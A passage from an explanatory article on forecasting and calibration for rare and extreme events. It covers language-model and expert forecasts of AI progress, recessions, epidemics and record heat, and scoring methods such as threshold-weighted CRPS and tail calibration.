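Forecasts were also more often too low than too high. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. In the historical measles data, the figure at 20 weeks was 82%, though this is partly because the starting points were chosen to fall before each peak. Pulling these forecasts toward the present level would have made most of them worse.

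Pulling the predictions toward a different centre would have helped a lot. Lee and colleagues took the changes seen in the other games and added them to the current value. This baseline had an error of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the best model. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had not seen the other games. Still, an operator with records of comparable cases could give them to the model or use the baseline directly.

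The same paper included new simulated epidemics, for which the models read a description of the disease and how fast it spread. More capable models again did better, with a correlation of +0.75. But standard epidemic equations, using only the numbers in the description, beat 17 of the 24 models. Those equations account for the slowdown that occurs as an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

### Choosing a correction

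Without reliable equations, an analyst can widen the forecast, pull all of it toward a central value, or combine a scenario in which growth continues with one in which it stops. Suppose an outbreak stands at 1,000 cases a week and has been doubling every two weeks. If that continues for eight more weeks, there will be about 16,000 cases a week, and the model gives a range of 12,000 to 20,000. If growth stops, the range is 0 to 2,000. Of 20 earlier outbreaks that grew this fast, 6 were still growing eight weeks later, so the analyst gives continued growth a weight of 30%.

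The table assumes that each range spreads its probability evenly, and that the outcome is 16,000 cases 30% of the time and 1,000 otherwise.

| Forecast | Median | Chance of more than 10,000 | CRPS at 16,000 | CRPS at 1,000 | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 16,000 | 100% | 670 | 13,670 | 9,770 |
| Growth breaks | 1,000 | 0% | 14,670 | 170 | 4,520 |
| Growth forecast pulled 70% of the way to 1,000 | 5,500 | 0% | 10,100 | 4,100 | 5,900 |
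| One wide range, 0 to 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 3,470 | 5,720 | 5,040 |
| 30% growth, 70% break | 1,430 | 30% | 7,670 | 1,420 | 3,290 |

Shrinking the forecast gives a range of 4,300 to 6,700 cases, which neither scenario produces. This improves on the model's original forecast, but it does worse than assuming growth will stop, and it removes any sign that cases might pass 10,000. Some forecasting software makes the same mistake even when no one shrinks its forecasts. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), general-purpose models for numerical series tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes if developers train them to minimize squared error. Here that would be 5,500 cases, the average of the two scenarios.

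The mixture has the best average score and assigns a 30% chance to more than 10,000 cases. But its median is only 1,430, so an operator who reports the median alone would hide the danger.

The mixture also depends on the 30% figure. If such growth continued more than about half the time, the single wide range would score better, so the wide range is a reasonable choice when nobody has counted past cases. The right weight changes with the horizon. If growth has a 10% chance of breaking each week, it has an 81% chance of lasting two weeks but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. A model that follows the trend will therefore forecast well at short range and badly at long range, as the more capable models did with measles.

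In the Brazilian example, halving the forecast would have left it 3.5 million times too high. Giving stabilization a weight above 50% would have brought the median down into the stabilized range, however high the growth scenario went. But the combined forecast's 90th percentile could still be absurdly high, so the growth scenario also needs a limit. For an epidemic, the size of the population provides one. Prices have no such ceiling, so an analyst would have to base the limit on how much prices rose during past hyperinflations.

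None of these studies applied a two-scenario mixture to a language model's forecasts. The closest test is the baseline from the other Freeciv games, which works like a mixture of many scenarios. It includes games where growth continued and games where it stopped, in their actual proportions, and it beat every model.

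## When forecasts close to precedent missed large changes

Past Freeciv games were a good guide to new ones because the rules of the game stayed the same. People who forecast AI progress, recessions and record temperatures have often stayed just as close to past experience and then missed a large change. Such misses are easy to remember, but they prove little without the rest of the record, including the years when little changed and the large changes that forecasters expected but that never happened.

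### AI progress in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. On four of them, AI advanced much faster than most participants had expected. Three were about scores on tests for language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

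| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur, against 1 in 500 for the experts. These figures are unfair to both groups because they assume the results are independent. A general advance in language models would raise all the scores together, so the four surprises may amount to little more than one. A superforecaster who accounted for this could give the combination a probability as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities.

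Forecasters in the tournament also predicted some large changes that did not happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

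Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

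Those results favour shrinkage on average. Whenever a simple rule has a lower average squared error than a forecaster, the best weighted average of the two gives the rule more than half the weight. But a rule can have a lower average error across a set of questions and still be badly wrong on the few that matter most. For example, a forecast of no change made in 2022 would have ruled out an AI gold medal.

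### Later forecasts of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a cautious group. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent predicted, so a figure above 1 means the predicted change was too small.

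| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
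| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Shrinking every predicted change would have made five of the seven forecasts worse. It would have improved the forecast for software repairs and greatly improved the one for public concern. The respondents were good at predicting most test scores but much worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory, where they overestimated some and underestimated others.

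The revenue forecast had two problems. The starting figure was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents then assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. Starting from the correct figure would have helped, but tripling it would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, which was outside the range that respondents were extrapolating from.

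*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more varied group: more than 300 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month along with about 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would mean solving about two, so this large miss was a difference of about three problems.

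Progress also outpaced the panel's forecasts from spring 2026. The research organization METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had happened within three weeks.

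### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Many of those with low forecasts relied on the base rate that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored this rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They often cited the olympiad gold medals and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

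This table compares the median expert's forecasts with those of the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last column shows the chance that anyone finds at least one solution if solutions keep arriving at random at a rate of one every 25 years.

| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland | One solution every 25 years |
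|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost exactly what the old rate implies. That may be a coincidence, since panellists disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more. Mayland objects to the old rate because the problems are about a century old on average, so counting one solution in 25 years makes them look too easy. One solution among seven problems open for a hundred years each would imply only about a 4% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2030. Mayland's own forecast was ten times as high, mainly because he took Hassabis's remark seriously.

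On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate machine checks found no errors.

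However, the panel's caution about 2027 will probably still be scored as correct. Mayland notes that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Even immediate publication would not have satisfied the rules before late 2028. The process took seven years for the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would also miss the 2030 deadline. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) praises the proof's historic significance but defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. An operator who scores forecasts by official resolutions could therefore count this as a success for caution, even though the proof came early.

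The wording also matters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024), which is about an AI "operating independently". Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The Riemann proof might not count there, because Alpöge says he guided the early approach.

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance to a solution that year. That forecast is harder to defend, but the proof doesn't show that it was wrong, because events with a 5% probability happen one time in twenty. Suppose that, before the proof, a reader thought there was a 90% chance that 5% was about right and a 10% chance that the correct figure was 50%. The proof was ten times as likely if 50% was correct, so it raises the odds that the forecasters were far too low from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

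One outcome can greatly change a reader's opinion of a forecaster, though how much depends on what the reader believed before. It can't show whether the right probability was 20%, 50% or 90%. The earlier underestimates of AI progress are not independent of one another, but they are a good reason to start with a probability above 10% that the forecasters were too low.

### Recessions

Economists' forecasts provide a much longer record, with many more ordinary years. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. The table shows how the consensus, the average of private economists' forecasts, changed as each year approached.

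| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Share of recession forecasts that were right | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points |

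The International Monetary Fund did no better. In its April forecasts for the following year, it predicted six of the 153 recessions and raised 14 false alarms. In a separate count quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the fund had never predicted a recession in a developed country more than a few months ahead.

Predicting only five of 153 recessions is weak evidence that economists had the wrong probabilities, because a growth forecast is a single number and predicts a recession only if it falls below zero. Suppose an economist forecasts 3% growth and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. She implicitly gives a recession a 12% chance, which is the historical rate, but she publishes only the 3% figure. If she had no early information about recessions, she could miss all 153 and still be well calibrated.

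The few early warnings were informative. When the consensus in April predicted a recession for the following year, one occurred 38% of the time, three times the base rate. Shrinking those forecasts toward normal growth would have hidden some of the only early signals in the data. All five correct predictions date from 2008 or later, so they may partly reflect greater alertness after the financial crisis began. Naked Capitalism's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* describes related research in which economists predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 as the previous year was ending. By September 2009 they expected eight countries to be in recession in 2010, and were right about three.

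An and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on picking out the recession years afterwards. If forecasters use new information fully, one revision gives no clue to the next, because any predictable part of the next revision should already be in the forecast. They compared the consensus revision between October and April with the one between April and the following October:

later revision = constant + 0.35 × earlier revision

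When economists had cut a growth forecast by one point by April, they tended to cut it by about another third of a point by October. An analyst who knew this in April could have made the second cut then. This pattern is better evidence of excessive caution than the missed recessions are, and it is a reason to make larger changes to the consensus forecast. Part of the delay may come from averaging, since a consensus moves too little when different economists learn different things. But the monetary fund publishes its own forecast rather than an average, and its revisions also had a positive slope, of 0.21.

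The reasons economists are slow to change their forecasts are less clear. They may lack timely data, their models may always predict a return to normal growth, or they may dislike absorbing bad news all at once. They may also fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct warning would help it. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* cites research by Gallo, Granger and Jeon in which individual forecasts followed the previous month's consensus, sometimes moving the whole group away from the eventual outcome.

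An and colleagues think lack of information explains more of the missed recessions than fear of false alarms does, because economists also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. But even good forecasts look too timid when years are sorted by outcome, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right. The San Francisco Fed reports that recoveries are much easier to predict than recessions, with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points at the start of a recovery year. That fits the idea that economists' models pull forecasts toward normal growth, which is the right direction in a recovery but the wrong one just before a recession.

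### Record weather and AI models

AI weather models can flatten extremes for a purely mathematical reason. Developers train many of them to minimize squared error, and for any forecast *f*,

average squared error = variance of the outcome + (*f* − mean outcome)²

The forecaster can't change the variance of the outcomes, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their mean. Suppose that today's weather leads to 34°C three days later in 70% of cases and 41°C in the other 30%, in a town whose record is 39°C. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the mean, 36.1°C, which is neither of the possible temperatures and doesn't show the 30% chance of a record. Its average squared error is 10.3, compared with 14.7 for always predicting 34°C and 34.3 for always predicting 41°C.

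An *ensemble* avoids the problem by producing many separate forecasts instead of their average. In a good ensemble of 50 forecasts, about 15 would show 41°C, so a reader could see the 30% chance of a record.

Earlier studies mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast, and they disagree. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts a finding that AI does worse than physics-based models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind with a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, which found that AI did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The results may differ partly because the studies define extremes differently. Decades of training data include many days in the hottest 5% but, by definition, none that break the record for that period.

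Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The physics-based forecast in many of these studies is a single detailed simulation, which may be too high or too low but is not smoothed by averaging. On record-breaking days, it was above the average of its own ensemble more than 80% of the time. Judging forecasts only on such days favors those that tend to predict higher temperatures. For example, someone who predicted 41°C every day would look perfect if judged only on the days that reached it.

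Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022. Two of the ensembles came from AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and a third came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The researchers also tested a version of the European ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any between 1979 and 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

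| Ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

The first and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead. Both AI systems gave records about the right probability, so generating an ensemble largely fixed the flattening in this test. The physics-based ensemble gave records too low a probability, and shrinking its warnings toward the base rate would have made that error worse. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London rose above every forecast that the physics-based ensemble made 36 and 12 hours ahead.

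The fitted correction improved the physics-based ensemble's scores overall, but the ensemble went from forecasting too few records to forecasting too many. The correction used a bell curve fitted to two years of mostly ordinary weather, and that curve had the wrong shape in the tail. Shrinking the corrected ensemble's record forecasts somewhat would have helped. Recalibrating other forecasters could cause the same problem.

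These results depend on what counts as the true temperature. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain about 620,000 and 800,000 record-breaking cases, and only about 320,000 appear in both. The AI systems did better at every forecast distance when judged against the main reconstruction, but against the other, the physics-based ensemble was better in some night-time forecasts at predicting whether a record would occur. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, by 7% to 19%, though half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

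The test also covers only one year and one variable, and the European centre has since made its ensemble more detailed. Temperature varies smoothly, so a year supplies a huge number of cases. Violent cyclones and extreme rainfall are much rarer, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI can forecast ones beyond the historical record. An ensemble does not remove that doubt, because the model has learned the spread of its forecasts from the same history. Wessel and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still predict them. These experiments test the ability to forecast a record-breaking storm more directly than another year of ordinary scores would.

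### Signs that were visible beforehand

A forecaster can often tell that a reference class reflects conditions that have since changed by asking how its cases came about. Mathematicians without capable AI produced the single Millennium Prize solution. The panel made its forecasts a month after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, so anyone could see that the way people did mathematics was changing. Nobody could estimate the new rate of solutions from that fact, but it was a good reason to give the old rate less weight.

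A driver that has moved outside its past range is a weaker sign of a large change. AI companies' revenue was growing unusually fast, and it kept growing faster than respondents expected. But forecasters also expected unusually fast progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, and it didn't happen. An unusual driver therefore justifies adding a scenario in which the change is much larger than any on record, but not moving the whole forecast to that scenario. The forecaster has to defend the probability they give it.

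Penalties for false alarms are easiest to find in AI systems. A weather model's developer chose squared error before the model made its first forecast, and anyone who can read a bot's prompt can see whether it favours the status quo. But outsiders have to infer economists' incentives from their forecasts, and An and colleagues could not distinguish the effects of those incentives from those of a lack of information.

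The revision test can reveal excessive caution from any of these causes without data on outcomes. Suppose an AI system updates its failure probabilities for a thousand banks every month. One bank's forecast may climb from 2% to 5% to 12% because the news keeps getting worse. But if increases across all the banks tend to be followed by further increases, and decreases by further decreases, the system is reacting too slowly. Its operator can detect this pattern and make the revisions larger before any bank fails.

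## Whether calibration can be measured for rare and extreme events

A pattern in a system's forecast revisions can show that it reacts too slowly to new information. Checking whether events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time requires outcomes, and rare events provide few of them. This matters because each of the four views on extreme forecasts rests on an assumption about how those forecasts turn out.

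### How many questions it takes

Suppose an AI system gives each of 1,000 banks a 1% chance of failing. If the forecasts are right, about ten banks will fail, though the number could easily be as low as four or as high as 16 by luck. If the true chance is 2%, about twenty will fail. An analyst who rejects the forecasts when 17 or more banks fail will catch this error a little under 80% of the time.

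For a stated probability *p* and a true probability *q*, the usual formula for the number of independent questions is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false accusation at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real error at 80%. The table also shows how much the error adds to the average score. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

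| Stated | True | Questions needed | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 70 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 30% | 15% | 64 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |

Detecting that events forecast at 1% actually happen 2% of the time takes about fourteen times as many questions as detecting that events forecast at 50% happen 67% of the time, although the two errors are similar in log-odds. For small probabilities, detecting an error of this size takes enough questions to expect about ten events, so a forecast of one in a million would need about ten million questions.

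Bold warnings are easier to check. About 64 banks flagged at 30% would be enough to tell whether the true failure rate among them is only 15%. But collecting 64 such warnings is difficult. If 1% of banks fail each year, a calibrated system can flag at most one bank in thirty at 30%, since otherwise more than 1% would fail. The operator therefore needs at least 1,900 forecasts to get 64 warnings, and far more if the system rarely issues them.

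All these figures assume independent questions. The regulator's 10,000 bank records, with 80 of the 100 failures in one crisis year, fall well short of that. Two banks' outcomes in the same year have a correlation of about 0.055 in those records. With *m* banks in each year and a correlation of *ρ*, the records are worth

10,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent cases, or about 180. They look ample for testing a 1% forecast but are much too few.

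*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, shows how much this can change a conclusion. In Polymarket's political markets, the calibration slope seemed significantly higher for large trades than for the smallest ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis grouped trades by market. On Kalshi, the difference remained significant, but the interval around it widened from 0.29–0.75 to 0.14–1.32.

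### How scores and charts hide errors in the tail

The Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. On ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.020 better than the best AI model. A system that predicted 1% whenever it should have predicted 2% would score only 0.0001 worse on those questions on average, which is a two-hundredth of that gap. It could therefore top a leaderboard while understating every rare risk by half.

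The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Its extra penalty for the wrong forecast is the average evidence that each question provides against that forecast, so multiplying it by the number of questions needed gives about 4 in every row of the table. But the penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 9.2 for 0.01%, and infinite for 0%. A constant forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 per question, so one miss at 0.01% is penalized about as much as thirteen questions answered with 50%. accelxr warns that a cautious forecaster facing only a few questions may hedge toward 50% to avoid such a large penalty.

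Developers often limit the log-loss penalty for a miss by clipping extreme forecasts. Murphy's system, for example, raises every forecast below 2% to 2%, so the penalty for a miss can't exceed 3.9. Clipping is sensible protection against a rare blunder, but it also removes the evidence that the blunder would have provided. Suppose a system gives one-in-a-million odds to events that happen one time in fifty. Its probabilities are too low by a factor of 20,000, but after clipping, its record would contain only 2% forecasts for events that happened 2% of the time, and it would look well calibrated. To check how accurate the system's extreme forecasts are, an operator has to store the original numbers as well as the clipped ones.

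Calibration charts can hide errors too, because the analyst has to group forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports a crowd's miscalibration as 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide and 0.0015 with groups five points wide. Narrow groups contain few forecasts, so some of the 0.0043 is probably luck. Wide groups average out luck, but they also average out real errors. If events forecast at 1% and events forecast at 5% both happen 3% of the time, a single group running from 1% to 5% can look perfectly calibrated.

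### Judging forecasts by the disasters that happened

If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, as they may be tempted to do when there are so few to learn from, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this general problem with the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 over the failure to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

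A simulation demonstrates this. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, and the noise has twice the variance of the signal. The best possible forecaster sees the signal and reports it. An uninformed forecaster always predicts the average, which is zero. An extremist forecaster sees the signal and always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
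|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the best forecaster overall, but better than every other forecaster when outcomes are extreme. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages 0.67 and noise supplies the rest. The best forecaster is therefore 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist, who predicts 3.17 on average, is 1.17 too high. Sorting the same cases by forecast shows the extremist's bias, because outcomes average 2.5 below its prediction at every forecast level.

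Forecasters who know they will be judged only after extreme events can exploit this. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which people ask whether anyone predicted the demand. A forecaster who expects that question only after a shortage has a reason to exaggerate the chance of one, because nobody will check the forecast if the shortage doesn't come.

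Looking only at surprises can also damage a good forecaster's reputation. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi had come to be seen as nearly infallible after calling every state correctly in the 2024 presidential election. In August 2026 they gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley won. One miss at 95% is weak evidence against the markets. Their 2024 record was also only weak evidence in their favor, because state results tend to move together.

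### Scoring the tail without selecting disasters

Lerch and colleagues say there is no obvious repair for single-number forecasts. For probability forecasts, the analyst can keep every case and change how much each threshold counts. The ordinary CRPS weights all thresholds equally, while a *threshold-weighted* CRPS gives more weight to the important ones. The simplest version ignores every threshold below a chosen level.

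Suppose an outbreak has a 30% chance of growing to 16,000 weekly cases and a 70% chance of falling back to 1,000. A hospital that can cope with 10,000 cases might score forecasts only on thresholds above that number.

| Forecast | Score if cases reach 16,000 | Score if they fall to 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues (12,000 to 20,000) | 670 | 4,670 | 3,470 |
| Growth breaks (0 to 2,000) | 6,000 | 0 | 1,800 |
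| 30% growth, 70% break | 3,420 | 420 | 1,320 |

If the hospital scored forecasts only on the outbreaks that overwhelmed it, the forecaster who always predicts growth would easily get the best score. The weighted score also penalizes that forecaster for the other outbreaks, and the honest mixture scores best.

Weighting a score toward extreme outcomes can make it harder to tell which of two forecasts is right. Lerch and colleagues point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics which suggests that the unweighted logarithmic score gives the most powerful test. Weighting discards information about ordinary outcomes, which in effect makes a small sample even smaller. A weighted score is most useful when all the forecasts are somewhat wrong and the user cares much more about errors above the threshold.

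No proper score, however it is weighted, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of this and extends it to any collection of proper scores. A forecast can match the true distribution up to an extremely high value, be completely wrong beyond it, and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

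### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore check the tail directly. For a high threshold *t*, a forecaster is *tail calibrated* if two things hold:

- Outcomes exceed *t* as often as the forecasts say, on average.
- When an outcome does exceed *t*, the forecast has the right distribution for how far beyond it goes.

If the forecast gives a 10% chance of flood water above 3 metres and a 1% chance of water above 5 metres, it implies that one in ten floods above 3 metres will pass 5. In general, a forecast that puts a probability *F*(*x*) on outcomes up to *x* implies the following distribution beyond the threshold:

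*F*ₜ(*x*) = (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

To test severity, the analyst takes each outcome above the threshold and finds where it falls in the distribution its forecast gave for such outcomes. If the forecasts are calibrated, ten percent should fall in the top tenth, ten percent in the next tenth, and so on. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome, but in practice the analyst has to choose a threshold that enough outcomes exceed.

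Both conditions need to be checked, because a forecast can meet one and fail the other. A forecaster who halves the probability of every water level above 3 metres still implies that one flood in ten passes 5 metres, so the severity looks right, but the forecast chance of a flood is half what it should be. A forecaster who knows how often dangerous conditions arise, but not when, can get the average chance of a flood right and the severity wrong. When an extreme flood comes, conditions were probably dangerous and the forecaster probably thought them ordinary, so the water rises far higher than the forecast allowed for.

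A forecast can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in the tail. Suppose each outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around a centre that the forecaster knows. The forecaster gives half the probability to that curve and half to a copy moved one unit up or down, choosing the direction by coin toss each time. The upward and downward errors cancel, so 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, 90% fall below its 90th, and the forecast passes an ordinary calibration check. But moving a bell curve up adds more probability to its upper tail than moving it down removes. If the centres are spread evenly between −3 and 3, outcomes exceed 3.23 in 4.9% of cases, but the forecaster gives this an average probability of 6.4%.

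### Training a model for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to make models tail calibrated during training. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, using three kinds of statistical model that correct the output of a physics-based ensemble. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. None of the three was tail calibrated after ordinary training, and making the model more flexible did not fix this.

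They then changed what training rewards. One version minimizes

average CRPS + *γ* × tail miscalibration

where *γ* sets how much the tail matters. Another replaces the second term with the threshold-weighted CRPS, and a third penalizes overall miscalibration. The table gives the results for the simplest of the three models, with *γ* set to 5. Every figure is a change from ordinary training, and negative numbers are better.

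| Added to the training objective | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS | CRPS above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail miscalibration | −65% | +187% | +4.8% | +1.2% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| Overall miscalibration | +10% | −17% | +0.3% | +1.0% |

Penalizing tail miscalibration reduced it but nearly tripled overall miscalibration. The increase was small in absolute terms, because the original model was well calibrated overall and the new one gave ranges that were only slightly too wide. More surprisingly, the new model was a little less accurate even above the threshold. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS achieved about two-thirds of the improvement with almost none of these drawbacks, and it would be the better choice for most users.

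The trade-off comes from the model's limits. The model has to describe each day's wind with a bell curve cut off at zero, and no such curve fits both ordinary and extreme winds. If a model could represent the true distribution, the same settings would give the best score and the best calibration everywhere. An imperfect model trained only for accuracy may be calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues mixed a forecast that was calibrated overall but not in the tail with one that was calibrated only in the tail. The mixture with the best logarithmic score gave the first forecast a weight of 72% and was calibrated in neither sense.

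A wind in the top 2.5% is also much more common than a once-in-a-century storm. The test period would contain about 1,400 station-days above the threshold if no data were missing, whereas nobody has data on 1,400 bank collapses or pandemics to train a model in the same way.

### A million questions

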